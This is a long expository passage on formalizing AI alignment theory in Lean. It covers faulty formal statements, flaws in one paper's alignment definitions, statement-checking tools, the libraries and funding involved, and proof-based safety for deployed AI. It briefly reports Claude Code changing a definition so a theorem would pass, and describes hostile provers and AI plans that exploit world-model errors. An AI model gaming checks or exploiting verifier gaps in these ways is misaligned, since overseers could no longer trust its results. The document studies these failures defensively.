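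Contradictory assumptions are easy to miss when they are far apart. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a deliberately obvious example, a theorem called `primes_are_odd` about a number p that is both prime and equal to 4. No such number exists, so Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem proves nothing about actual primes. The same lecture describes a real project that builds the functions on a scientific calculator from a single operation. Two of its side results depend on a condition that nobody has shown can be satisfied. The project labels these results clearly, but someone who saw only that they had compiled wouldn't know about the problem.

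Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero. If the hypothesis `hq` of `cost_bound` were `0 ≤ q` instead of `0 < q`, the theorem would still be provable, and for a `q` of 0 it would guarantee an expected cost of zero. That guarantee would be empty, because `quant` is then 0 everywhere and the agent never picks anything. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of an AI that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the number type. Lean defaults to natural numbers, whose division rounds down, and the AI ends up with a valid proof that 3/2 = 1.

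Yanahama and Sannai also list quantifier errors among the common patterns. For example, the quantilizer bound should hold for every q. If the formal statement required only that, for each set of costs, the bound hold for some q, a prover could choose q = 1 and finish immediately.

It is harder to find out how often AI systems make such mistakes. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2022 analysis of 150 failed translations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common problem, and a 2025 account of numerous faulty statements from people formalizing Erdős problems. Neither gives an error rate for current systems. An analysis of failures alone can't show how often they happen, and models have changed a great deal since 2022.

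Even a low rate of mistranslation would matter at the scale on which developers now translate mathematics. The Goedel-Prover team formalized 1.64 million problem statements, so an error rate of 1 per cent would leave 16,400 wrong, far too many for people to find by reading. Mistranslations do limited harm in training, because a prover can still practise on them, but a single one could ruin a safety argument.

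### An aligned AI that doesn't care what happens

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a basic result of decision theory about preferences between lotteries, such as a 70 per cent chance of a car and a 30 per cent chance of a bicycle. If someone's preferences satisfy a few axioms, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the theorem in Lean and includes a section called "Formal Foundations for AI Alignment" that advertises machine-checked guarantees.

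The Lean code in that section defines what it means for an AI system to have aligned preferences, but contains no theorem about such systems. To count as aligned, an AI must have preferences that satisfy the axioms and a utility function that represents those preferences. It must also meet a safety condition and a condition on deference to people.

The safety condition says that for any lottery with some chance of a catastrophic outcome, there must be a lottery that the AI likes at least as much. Every AI meets this condition, even one whose favourite outcome is a catastrophe, because every lottery is at least as good as itself. Requiring a lottery that the AI likes strictly more would rule out only AIs for which a catastrophe is the best outcome or tied for best, so an AI could still rank a catastrophe second out of a thousand outcomes.

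According to the paper's appendix, the deference condition should make the AI follow clear human preferences, but the code reverses the two lotteries. If people prefer a cure to a plague, the condition as written requires the AI to rank the plague at least as high as the cure.

One of the axioms, continuity, contains a more basic mistake. Suppose someone prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. The usual axiom requires that some gamble between the car and nothing is better than the bicycle, and that some other gamble is worse. It applies only when the middle option is strictly between the other two. Li's version also applies when the middle option is as good as the best one, so the car can take the place of the bicycle. Some gamble between the car and nothing must then be better than a guaranteed car. But the paper also proves from another axiom that any such gamble is worse than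 the car, so nobody who prefers a car to nothing can satisfy both axioms.

Only indifference between all lotteries satisfies every axiom. An indifferent AI also passes the safety and deference conditions, so the only AI that meets the paper's definition of alignment is one that doesn't care what happens. A utility of 0 for every outcome is correct for such an AI, and the paper's placeholder function for constructing utilities happens to always return 0. A comment in the code lists outputs for three technology stocks, starting with 0.85 for Apple, but the code never runs the function.

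In the part on reward learning, the code adds an axiom that a reward model which fits suitable data has rational preferences, although the text presents this as a proven result. The axiom is false as written, because the code lets a reward model have any preferences, and the intended ones are only a default. For example, if a dataset has only one comparison, in which A beats B, then a model that prefers A to B and can't compare anything else fits the data. But the axiom implies that this model can compare any two lotteries. Anyone who uses the axiom can therefore prove a contradiction, and from that any statement.

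Some of the paper's results avoid these problems, such as its proof that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the independence axiom. This axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which is better. The paper reports checking such preferences against all the axioms, but the printed code checks only independence. A continuity check for someone who prefers a car to nothing would have failed and revealed the mistake.

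### Protecting the statement

The proposal on Manifund would use AI mostly for proofs, and not for definitions or statements. A mathematician first writes a short article in ordinary mathematical language, with the definitions and theorems but no proofs or commentary, and then writes a target file in Lean that follows the article closely. This file looks like the quantilizer code above, with a few sanity-check lemmas and with `sorry` in place of the proofs. An AI prover fills in the proofs in a separate solution file.

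The next step is to compare the two files, because the prover may have changed more than the proofs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, according to the proposal's author. Comparator, the tool used in Lean's strictest checking procedure, reads a configuration file that names the target, the solution, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. It compiles the solution in isolation, checks that each theorem's statement and all the definitions it uses are the same in both files, and runs the proofs through the kernel again. If a prover had changed `quant` to return `D a`, Comparator would reject the solution even though the proof was valid.

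An older tool, SafeVerify, makes a similar comparison between two files that Lean has already compiled. It checks that the solution contains everything in the target and uses only the three standard axioms, and it replays the proofs through the kernel. But someone has to compile the solution first, and a malicious file can run its own code during compilation. SafeVerify is therefore a reasonable check on an honest prover's work but offers less protection against a hostile prover.

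An axiom audit with `#print axioms` would expose a leftover `sorry`, or a theorem that used the false axiom about reward learning. It would miss the faulty continuity condition in the same paper, because that condition is part of the definition of a preference relation and not, despite its name, a Lean axiom. The audit doesn't list definitions or hypotheses. To catch such a mistake, someone has to give at least one realistic example that meets all the conditions, such as ten equally likely actions for the quantilizer or one person who wants a car.

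Another defence is for a second person to write the statement without seeing the first version, and then prove in Lean that one version implies the other, as happened with the natural latents theorem. People can also have the Lean code translated back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original claim. In the calculator project, Anthropic's Claude coordinated the work and OpenAI's Codex did the back-translation.

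People still have to read the definitions, and a large project may have thousands. *Lean Atlas* includes an algorithm that picks out the ones that can affect what a chosen theorem means. It ignores anything that appears only in a proof, because the kernel checks proofs. For `cost_bound`, a reader would need to read the statement, `quant` and `better`, but no helper lemmas. For the main theorem of the Brownian motion project, the algorithm cut the items to review from 227 to 14. Yanahama and Sannai report average reductions of 94 to 99 per cent in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27 per cent in a cryptography project with many definitions.

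Formal work on AI safety may be closer to the cryptography project, since it needs so many new definitions. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post from the formal methods company Galois, describes a 2025 attempt to formalize an old paper about programs that run several tasks at once. The post reports that definitions made up more than 60 per cent of the Lean code, although its line counts suggest closer to half. Some of Claude's conceptual mistakes caused no error message, and they were hard to undo because Claude had written them into comments that it later relied on. According to the post, these mistakes were rare but delayed the work so much that the project probably took longer than it would have by hand.

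### What the tools can't catch

Comparator, SafeVerify and the axiom audit wouldn't detect a misleading theorem name, such as `agent_is_safe`, in the target file. Independent formalization wouldn't help much either, because two people can state the same bound correctly and both overestimate what it means. The quantilizer bound depends on conditions that a reader has to compare with the real situation.

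One assumption is that hidden effects can only be harmful. Suppose the lowest-ranked of the ten actions has a hidden benefit, which counts as a cost of −1. The trusted distribution's expected cost is then −0.1, so the bound would be −0.4. But the quantilizer never takes that action, so its expected cost is 0, which exceeds the bound. According to *When to use quantilization*, if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

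The trusted distribution also has to be safe enough. If a human trader's actions cause a crash one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could cause a crash as often as one time in ten. The theorem covers only a single decision, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With a q of 0.1, each choice can make an action ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of six choices can become a million times as likely.

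The theorem is also about the exact distribution Q, but a developer would probably train a neural network to approximate it. Carey did this for three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. The quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard in all three than agents trained to maximize the stated reward. But only one task, a pinball game, met the theorem's condition on hidden effects, since its hidden term was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey expected quantilizers to do best in pinball, but they did somewhat worse there than plain imitation. They did best in a hopping-robot task, where the theorem gave no guarantee.

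## Which libraries and tools are missing?

The quantilizer file in Lean is short because Mathlib already contains real numbers and finite sums. In a comment under *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, the undergraduate behind the 2024 essay reported spending a few weeks learning Lean, then finding that nobody had formalized most of the objects their questions involved, such as probabilistic networks, computational complexity and Nash equilibria. A project to define them soon grew too large for one student, and the winter break ended. People and AI systems have since written many of the missing definitions, but these are spread across separate libraries that don't always work together.

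### What Lean can express in late 2026

Computational complexity has changed the most. In November 2025, Bailey (2025) reported in the discussion thread *Complexity Theory in CSLib* that the P versus NP problem had been added to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems in Lean. Bailey had to define the complexity classes first, and suggested adding PSPACE and others to CSLib, a new library that aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Contributors could then prove the known relationships between the classes, which would help show that the definitions were right.

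*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the library's early contents as automata, a linear logic, some theory of programming languages and a few sorting and searching algorithms, with complexity theory planned for 2027. The library's first tool for measuring running time is a counter that programmers advance by hand. In merge sort, for example, they add one tick per comparison and can then prove that sorting 1,000 items takes at most 10,000 comparisons. If they forget a tick, the proof is about a count that is too low. The counter also can't be used to prove that no algorithm does better, so it doesn't help with the impossibility results that alignment researchers want.

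By October 2026, a project called *Complexitylib* had overtaken this plan. It defines Turing machines in detail, along with P, NP, PSPACE and classes for randomized computation. It contains proofs of many textbook theorems, including the PCP theorem. It also includes a proof that its definition of polynomial time is equivalent to CSLib's. Another library, *descriptive complexity*, defines many of the same classes through logic and relates those definitions to machines, so researchers can compare two independent definitions of PSPACE.

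Debate theory needs results and definitions that *Complexitylib* doesn't appear to provide. The library lists only the easier half of the theorem IP = PSPACE among its main results, that interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE. The harder half, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, lets a weak judge settle hard questions. The library's documentation also lists deterministic, nondeterministic and probabilistic machines, but not the oracle machines that debate theorists use to represent human judgement.

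Probability was already better covered. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) formalizes a probability textbook and reports that language models can now use Mathlib to prove the central limit theorem. A 2023 project led by Terence Tao defined entropy and mutual information in Lean, the quantities in the natural latents conjecture. The Brownian motion project has constructed that process and is working towards stochastic integrals.

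The standard model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions affect its next state and its reward. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) includes these processes in an AI-written library for economics and computation. The library has about 50,000 lines on probability and random processes but fewer than 500 on complexity, and its game theory covers auctions and stable matching. In 2025, Shangtong Zhang proved in Lean that Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, converges.

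Formal libraries for statistical learning theory have grown quickly too. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalizes a large part of the theory, including how far averages over a sample can differ from the true averages. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) describes a library with proofs that stochastic gradient descent converges and that neural networks can approximate a wide class of functions. These results are useful background, but standard generalization bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and alignment researchers often want to know what happens when the distribution changes.

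Nash equilibria turn out to be easy to define:

```
def IsNash {P : Type} [DecidableEq P] {S : P → Type}
    (u : P → (∀ i, S i) → ℝ) (s : ∀ i, S i) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, ∀ t : S i, u i (Function.update s i t) ≤ u i s
```

Here `P` is the set of players, `S i` contains player i's strategies, `u` gives the payoffs, and `s` assigns each player a strategy. The last line states that no player gains by switching to another strategy `t` while the others keep theirs. Randomized strategies and Nash's theorem that an equilibrium exists take more work to formalize. But a debate theorem doesn't need Nash's theorem if it specifies the honest strategy and shows that it is the best reply.

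A probabilistic or causal network is a directed graph with a rule at each node for drawing its value from its parents' values. Mathlib has both directed graphs and rules of this kind. Most of the work is in formalizing the theory built on them, such as results about which variables an intervention can affect. Provability logic studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, and researchers in agent foundations use it to model agents that read each other's source code. A Lean project called Foundation covers logics of this kind and includes proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

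### Every definition in one debate theorem

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean code for the 2023 debate theorem with random human answers, illustrates what an alignment theorem needs in practice. Besides the debate itself, it has to define the random oracle and a limit on how sensitive a computation's result is to the oracle's answers.

*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) explains the main definitions. The lowest level is `Prob`, a finite set of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. Mathlib has a more general type that allows infinitely many outcomes, but anyone who uses it to take an average has to prove that the sum converges. Irving found this annoying enough to write the simpler `Prob`. The next level is `Comp`, a computation that can return a result, draw a random value or ask an oracle a yes-or-no question. The computation has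 no other access to the oracle, so the number of questions measures how much it uses the oracle.

In each round of the debate protocol, Alice gives a probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. If Bob accepts the probability, the program sets the bit to 1 with that probability and adds the bit to the transcript. If he objects, the judge, Vera, decides who is right and the debate ends. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the answer.

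| What the full theorem needs | In the 2023 debate code | In general libraries in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of bits | Uses existing definitions | Yes |
| Finite probability distributions and averages | Custom | Mathlib has a more general type |
| A random oracle | Custom | Easy to build from Mathlib's distributions |
| A computation that can draw random values and query the oracle | Custom | *Complexitylib* has probabilistic machines but lists no oracle machines |
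| A limit on sensitivity to the oracle | Custom | Specific to this theory |
| Moves, transcript, one round and the whole debate | Custom | Specific to debate |
| Honest strategies for Alice, Bob and Vera | Custom | Specific to debate |
| What it means for the protocol to be correct | Custom | Specific to debate |
| Number of oracle queries | Custom | Needs an oracle model first |
| The rest of the running time | Missing | Yes, for ordinary Turing machines |
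| Memory use | Missing | Yes, for ordinary Turing machines |
| A class of questions that a Turing machine can decide | Replaced by a custom model of computation | Yes, without oracles |

Irving's team could therefore state and prove the central claim without any complexity library. They did not connect it to standard complexity theory, but most of the pieces needed to do so now exist. The main missing piece is an oracle machine that fits *Complexitylib*'s other models.

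Other debate papers could reuse these definitions, though sometimes only with changes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies the same kind of protocol, with Alice's chance of winning as her payoff, but Alice wins any debate that Bob doesn't interrupt, whereas in Irving's code the last bit decides. A shared library would need both versions, or a proof of when they agree. Newer protocols also need definitions of stability and of how a question splits into subclaims. Li and colleagues show that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a known measure of how much a function's output depends on its inputs. *Complexitylib* already covers some related measures.

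### Translating whole textbooks

AI agents can now write libraries much faster than people. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system built at Meta translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean in one week. The book has more than 500 pages, and most of its content was new to Mathlib. About 30,000 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5, worked on shared code. Some wrote the definitions and statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, others filled in the proofs, and reviewers accepted or rejected each change. The result has 130,000 lines, about 6 per cent of the size of Mathlib, and covers all 340 definitions and theorems that the team had targeted.

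The computing cost about $100,000, or $200 a page. Gloeckle and colleagues think better coordination could cut this by a factor of three to ten, partly because about half of the input tokens went to agents that never resumed after a restart. They estimate that Lean needs the contents of 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks before people can state most modern research theorems in it. At the same price per book, that would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Alignment theory needs far fewer books. Ten on complexity, learning theory, game theory and related subjects would cost about $1 million, or perhaps $100,000 if the cost per book fell tenfold.

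Definitions caused some of the worst problems. Agents working on different chapters defined the same type of partition three times. One of them then wrote a shared version to replace these, and for a short time all four existed. The book takes five pages to define an operation called the Bender–Knuth involution. Agents wrote two definitions of it, and both were wrong. Other agents then proved whatever lemmas were true of the wrong definitions. Where a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples but didn't fix the definition. An error in the definition of an honest debater could survive in the same way, as long as most of the lemmas about it were true.

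A later talk from Meta, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, presents the ATLAS library, which covers 26 textbooks in 500,000 lines. That is about 19,000 lines per book, so ATLAS probably either covers many of them less fully than the combinatorics book was covered or relies more on Mathlib. The agents translated most of the books separately, which risks more duplicate definitions. The talk also describes "infrastructure panic", in which agents give up easily when they find that background theory is missing. This could be a common problem in alignment, where much of the background is new.

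Some projects have deliberately chosen fields that existing libraries barely cover. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) applied an agent to a textbook on solving differential equations numerically, a subject almost absent from Mathlib. The agents in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) first mapped how all the concepts in a logic textbook depend on one another. They then wrote the basic types, functions and theorem statements, in that order, and left the proofs until later.

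*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should aim to formalize entire theories instead of translating single statements. In its example from Euclidean geometry, the best method translates 71.4 per cent of statements correctly, but only because people had already defined points, angles and triangles in Lean. The opposing view is that an expert can write a detailed plan and let AI translate it one lemma at a time. An AI system formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem this way in three weeks. Min and colleagues reply that Mathlib already had the complex analysis this proof needed, and that such plans take experts a long time to write.

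Irving's code suggests that alignment researchers can state their theorems without waiting for entire theories. But Gloeckle and colleagues warn that going straight to research results often produces definitions that suit only one theorem. A full theory also allows the test Bailey wanted, because a faulty definition of PSPACE would probably break the proof of some well-known fact about it.

### Review and upkeep

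Somebody has to check that all this code means what it should, and even formal statements written by hand are often wrong. Min and colleagues cite 118 mistakes among the 371 problems (31.8 per cent) in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. PutnamBench had at least 58 mistakes among 672 problems (8.6 per cent). Automatic checks don't remove the need for review. One program that compares formal statements is right 98 per cent of the time when it reports that two are equivalent, but it misses more than half of the equivalent pairs.

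Garg calls this step the key bottleneck. Each paper in EconCSLib has a short file containing only its definitions and theorem statements. Language models translate this file back into natural language and compare the result with the paper, although they may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the Lean. A person can then confirm each match on a dashboard. Writing the Lean costs only about $50 per paper, a little under a week's quota of a $200 monthly subscription. By June 2026, Garg had fully formalized 11 papers. Two others still needed results from complexity theory, which *Complexitylib* may now provide.

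Maintaining the code can take more computing than proving the theorems. In the combinatorics project, maintainer agents used 54 per cent of all tokens, the agents assigned to proofs used 30 per cent, and the reviewers used 6 per cent. The maintainers mainly repaired and reorganized code, but they also filled some gaps in proofs.

Even finished libraries need regular updates, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. CSLib ran on Lean 4.28 when its developers wrote *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026), and *Complexitylib* had moved to 4.35 by October. The debate code still depends on the Mathlib release for Lean 4.8, from mid-2024, according to its package page, *debate*. Anyone who wanted to connect it to a modern complexity library such as *Complexitylib* would first have to update it across 27 Lean versions.

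*Tau Ceti*, a project of the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO (the non-profit that develops Lean), is an attempt to organize this work on a large scale. People write roadmaps of what to formalize, and AI systems write, review and maintain all the code. The AI reviewers follow public instructions to look for mistranslations and empty statements. An updater checks for a newer version of Mathlib every hour, and AI systems repair any code that the new version breaks.

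Tau Ceti's organizers admit that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, and hope that trust will grow as more theorems build on them. They also have almost no budget. Contributors pay for the AI systems that write their code, and the automatic reviews of each change are currently switched off, so people run them by hand. The roadmaps so far cover pure mathematics, such as differential equations and knot theory. The project leaves recent research to other projects, so debate protocols wouldn't belong in it, but the standard probability theory they rely on probably would.

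### Projects aimed at alignment

The Manifund proposal *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* would produce a public collection of AI safety results in Lean, with statements written by humans and proofs written by AI. The candidates include quantilizers, logical induction, and work by Wentworth and Kosoy. The author asked for between $7,000 for two months and $30,000 for six. The proposal had no bids as of July 2026.

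The author also wanted to offer formal bounties if there was time. A researcher would post a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the money would go to whoever submitted a solution that passed Comparator. Under this rule, a faulty proof wouldn't have closed the natural latents bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell would have had to choose an exact constant in advance.

The tools for such bounties are nearly ready. Lean FRO plans to include Comparator with Lean by February 2027. It is also expanding Palomar, a public registry that records the exact statement of each verified result and the libraries it depends on.

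Formal Conjectures is a working model for the question bank that the 2024 essay's author hadn't managed to build, because it states open problems in a form an AI prover can attempt. With *Complexitylib*'s definitions, a bank for alignment could already include the question of whether PSPACE is larger than P. It could also include the problem about the judge who must read log₂ n + 6 bits once someone defines that kind of debate in Lean.

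The pilot on attention heads received funding. Its proposal, *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, promises a reusable Lean library for interpretability as well as new theorems. Another proposal, *there is no systematic pipeline for graduate level formal*, sought a $5,000 stipend for the organizer of a programme in Bonn that would teach 15 to 20 graduate mathematicians to formalize proofs in Lean.

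These sums are small compared with the money available for AI in mathematics generally. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* reports that one fund gave $18 million to 29 teams in its first round. The average grant was about $620,000, more than 20 times the largest budget for the collection of alignment statements.

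## Could a proof cover a real AI system acting in the world?

The theorems that alignment researchers have put into Lean so far are about idealized debaters, learners and agents. Some researchers want to go much further and prove that a particular AI system, connected to real machines, won't cause harm. This is the most ambitious use anyone has proposed for AI provers. It would take a huge number of proofs, which provers may well be able to supply. It would also take a mathematical description of the part of the world the system can affect, and a better prover doesn't provide that.

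### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending proof-carrying code to hardware. In proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Under their plan, an AI chip would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met the chip's rules. Drones, factories and DNA synthesizers would check a proof or a cryptographic signature before each action.

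Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating. The attackers would have to defeat all of these checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A neural network would discover a useful method, then AI systems would rewrite it as code and prove that the code meets a specification that people control. This is plausible for a routine that sorts a list or schedules trains, but much less so for translation or conversation, where, as Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say, learned systems outperform anything people know how to program. If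 nobody can extract the method from the network, developers have to either use the network without a proof or do without its abilities.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches, some of which leave the neural network in place. Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

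Suppose a neural network controls the speed of a shuttle on a straight, fixed route, and a small program can override it by braking. The world model has four assumptions: the shuttle never exceeds 15 metres per second, its sensors correctly report the distance to any obstacle, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act (during which the shuttle doesn't speed up), and they then reduce its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. The specification is that the shuttle never hits a stationary object.

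At speed v, the shuttle covers 0.2v metres before the brakes act and at most v²/10 metres while braking to a stop. The override is therefore safe if it always brakes before the distance ahead falls below 0.2v + v²/10, which is 25.5 metres at top speed. This short proof holds at every permitted speed and whatever the neural network does, so nobody has to understand the network.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the shuttle by only 3 metres per second every second. The shuttle brakes 25.5 metres from the obstacle, as the proof requires, and hits it at about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres an hour. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes is false.

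Engineers can protect against this by assuming the worst brakes they think possible. With a figure of 3, the shuttle has to start braking 40.5 metres away. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to use similarly cautious assumptions wherever feasible. Because nobody can predict people accurately, they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving safety in every case, without estimating how likely each is.

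This caution makes the system less useful, and the shuttle would have to stay parked if the model allowed for everything a pedestrian could physically do. If a pedestrian might step out and stop 10 metres ahead, the shuttle can go no faster than about 9 metres per second, even on a dry road. If the pedestrian might step out 1 metre ahead, the limit is about 2.3 metres per second, a slow jog.

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a compromise. The car has a full set of rules for the situations in its world model and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. While it drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. In the shuttle's case, the speed limit could drop when a sensor detects a wet road, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor detecting it in time.

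The paper ranks the options for each of the three parts by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | A weak version | A middle version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | Level 0: no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Level 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
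| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | Level 1: a group of people judges the system | Level 3: people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state | Level 7: a complete description of everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | Level 10: a proved limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

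Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers can stop after a finite time and know how much they haven't covered. Level 9 gives a proven upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. Level 9 is enough for a machine-checked proof.

The specification for the shuttle is at level 3. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be much harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider using neural networks to define such concepts inside a formal specification. The proof would then show that the system avoids whatever the network classifies as harm, so any mistake in the classifier becomes a mistake in the guarantee. (Even a specification without neural networks can fail to say what its author meant, as the quantilizer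 examples showed.)

### How a wrong model limits the guarantee

Suppose someone proves that a system's chance of causing a disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. If we know nothing about what happens in that case, we have to assume the worst. The total chance of disaster is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099,

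or about 1 per cent. If a better prover improves the proved bound to one in a billion, the total is still about 1 per cent. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would cut it to about half a per cent.

The true risk may be far lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to disaster. But claiming a lower figure requires evidence from outside the proof, such as tests.

The guarantee from a proof weakens the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model of the world has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof for n steps will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is 99.6 per cent for an hour, 92 per cent for a day and 55 per cent for a week.

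These calculations also assume the model's errors occur at random, but a capable AI system might seek them out. Suppose a world model classifies a million plans as safe, but 100 of them are dangerous. A plan picked at random from the million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, but an AI pursuing a dangerous outcome can pick one of the 100 every time. An AI that ranks plans by profit may seem harmless, but it can do the same if the most profitable plans exploit the model's mistakes.

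Critics argue that engineers' design rules work well for people who want a bridge to stay up, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow all the rules and still design one that did. Omohundro accepts that today's rules wouldn't stop such a designer. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of adversaries. That would be a real improvement, but someone has to specify the class, and an adversary cleverer than the people who wrote the specification may do something outside it.

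### Can anyone build the models?

Critics with engineering experience doubt that researchers can adequately model the most serious threats. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to rule out internal faults in the rover's software. That guarantee didn't cover the physical descent or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore cut a failure rate of 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

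Omohundro replies that people already trust their lives to models. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely fall down, because engineers have equations for how bridges behave and know when those equations apply. If someone wrote the design rules in Lean, an AI could prove that a particular bridge follows them, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

Provers could make such checks easy, and they would catch careless or corrupt work. But the history of bridges suggests that most of the safety comes from better models, which engineers developed without machine-checked proofs. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

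Biology is harder because its models are much worse. The critics argue that predicting from a new virus's genome whether it would harm people would require simulating a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The data needed for such a simulation are also missing. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would need 1.4 million petabytes.

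Omohundro answers that proofs don't always need simulations. Suppose that every hour a greenhouse's heating and cooling reduce the gap between its actual and target temperatures to 90 per cent of what it was, and the weather then adds at most 1 degree to the gap. If the gap is 10 degrees or less now, it will be at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 degrees in an hour, and the same argument applies to every hour after that. This proves that the gap will never exceed 10 degrees, without predicting the temperature at any particular time. A prover could find such arguments. But nobody knows a rule this simple and reliable for the human immune system, and a prover can't discover one through mathematics alone.

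Another reply is to prove something narrower. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, or that it makes only sequences a regulator has signed. These are claims about software, and AI provers could help a great deal with them. But they are much weaker than the claim that a design is safe for humans, which the 2023 paper described proving. The regulator would have to decide which sequences to sign, and could approve a dangerous new virus by mistake.

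Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good enough world models must be possible if the worst fears about AI are justified. An AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan to take over would need to predict the world accurately, so people could have an accurate model too. This argument is weaker than it looks because the AI's model might be a neural network that nobody can audit, which is level 1 on their scale. The AI could also manage with a poor model by trying many things and correcting its mistakes, while a safety guarantee has to hold every time. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them.

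Even without physics or biology, an AI system's surroundings can be too complicated to model. Suppose an AI agent sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database, and they happen to trigger an unknown bug that damages it. A proof that the agent never causes such damage would need a model of that database, including the bug, and of every other system the agent can reach online. It's much easier to prove that a program is safe from attack than to prove that it will never damage anything else.

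The critics also predicted in 2024 that AI wouldn't help enough until it was far beyond human experts, which would be too late. Omohundro repeated a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and he was right about proving. But the critics had already granted that AI would help with proofs, and their doubts were mainly about models and specifications. AI systems can now write models quickly and look for flaws in them, but somebody still has to take the physical measurements the models depend on, such as how well the brakes work on a wet road.

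### Is this the machine in the proof?

Anyone can check a proof in Lean on their own computer, but it is harder to check that the proof applies to a particular machine. A DNA synthesizer might have a faulty chip or a back door that isn't in the design. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't directly tell which model is answering. Critics conclude that relying on proofs about physical systems would require frequent inspections, which AI companies might not allow.

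Omohundro proposes secure chips that hold a secret key and erase it if anyone tampers with them. The chip signs a statement about what it is running with the key, and other machines check the signature. This would replace many inspections with trust in the chip, but the chip is a physical object, and a proof about the software doesn't cover hardware faults. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until bits in neighbouring cells flip, which can let the program break the security rules.

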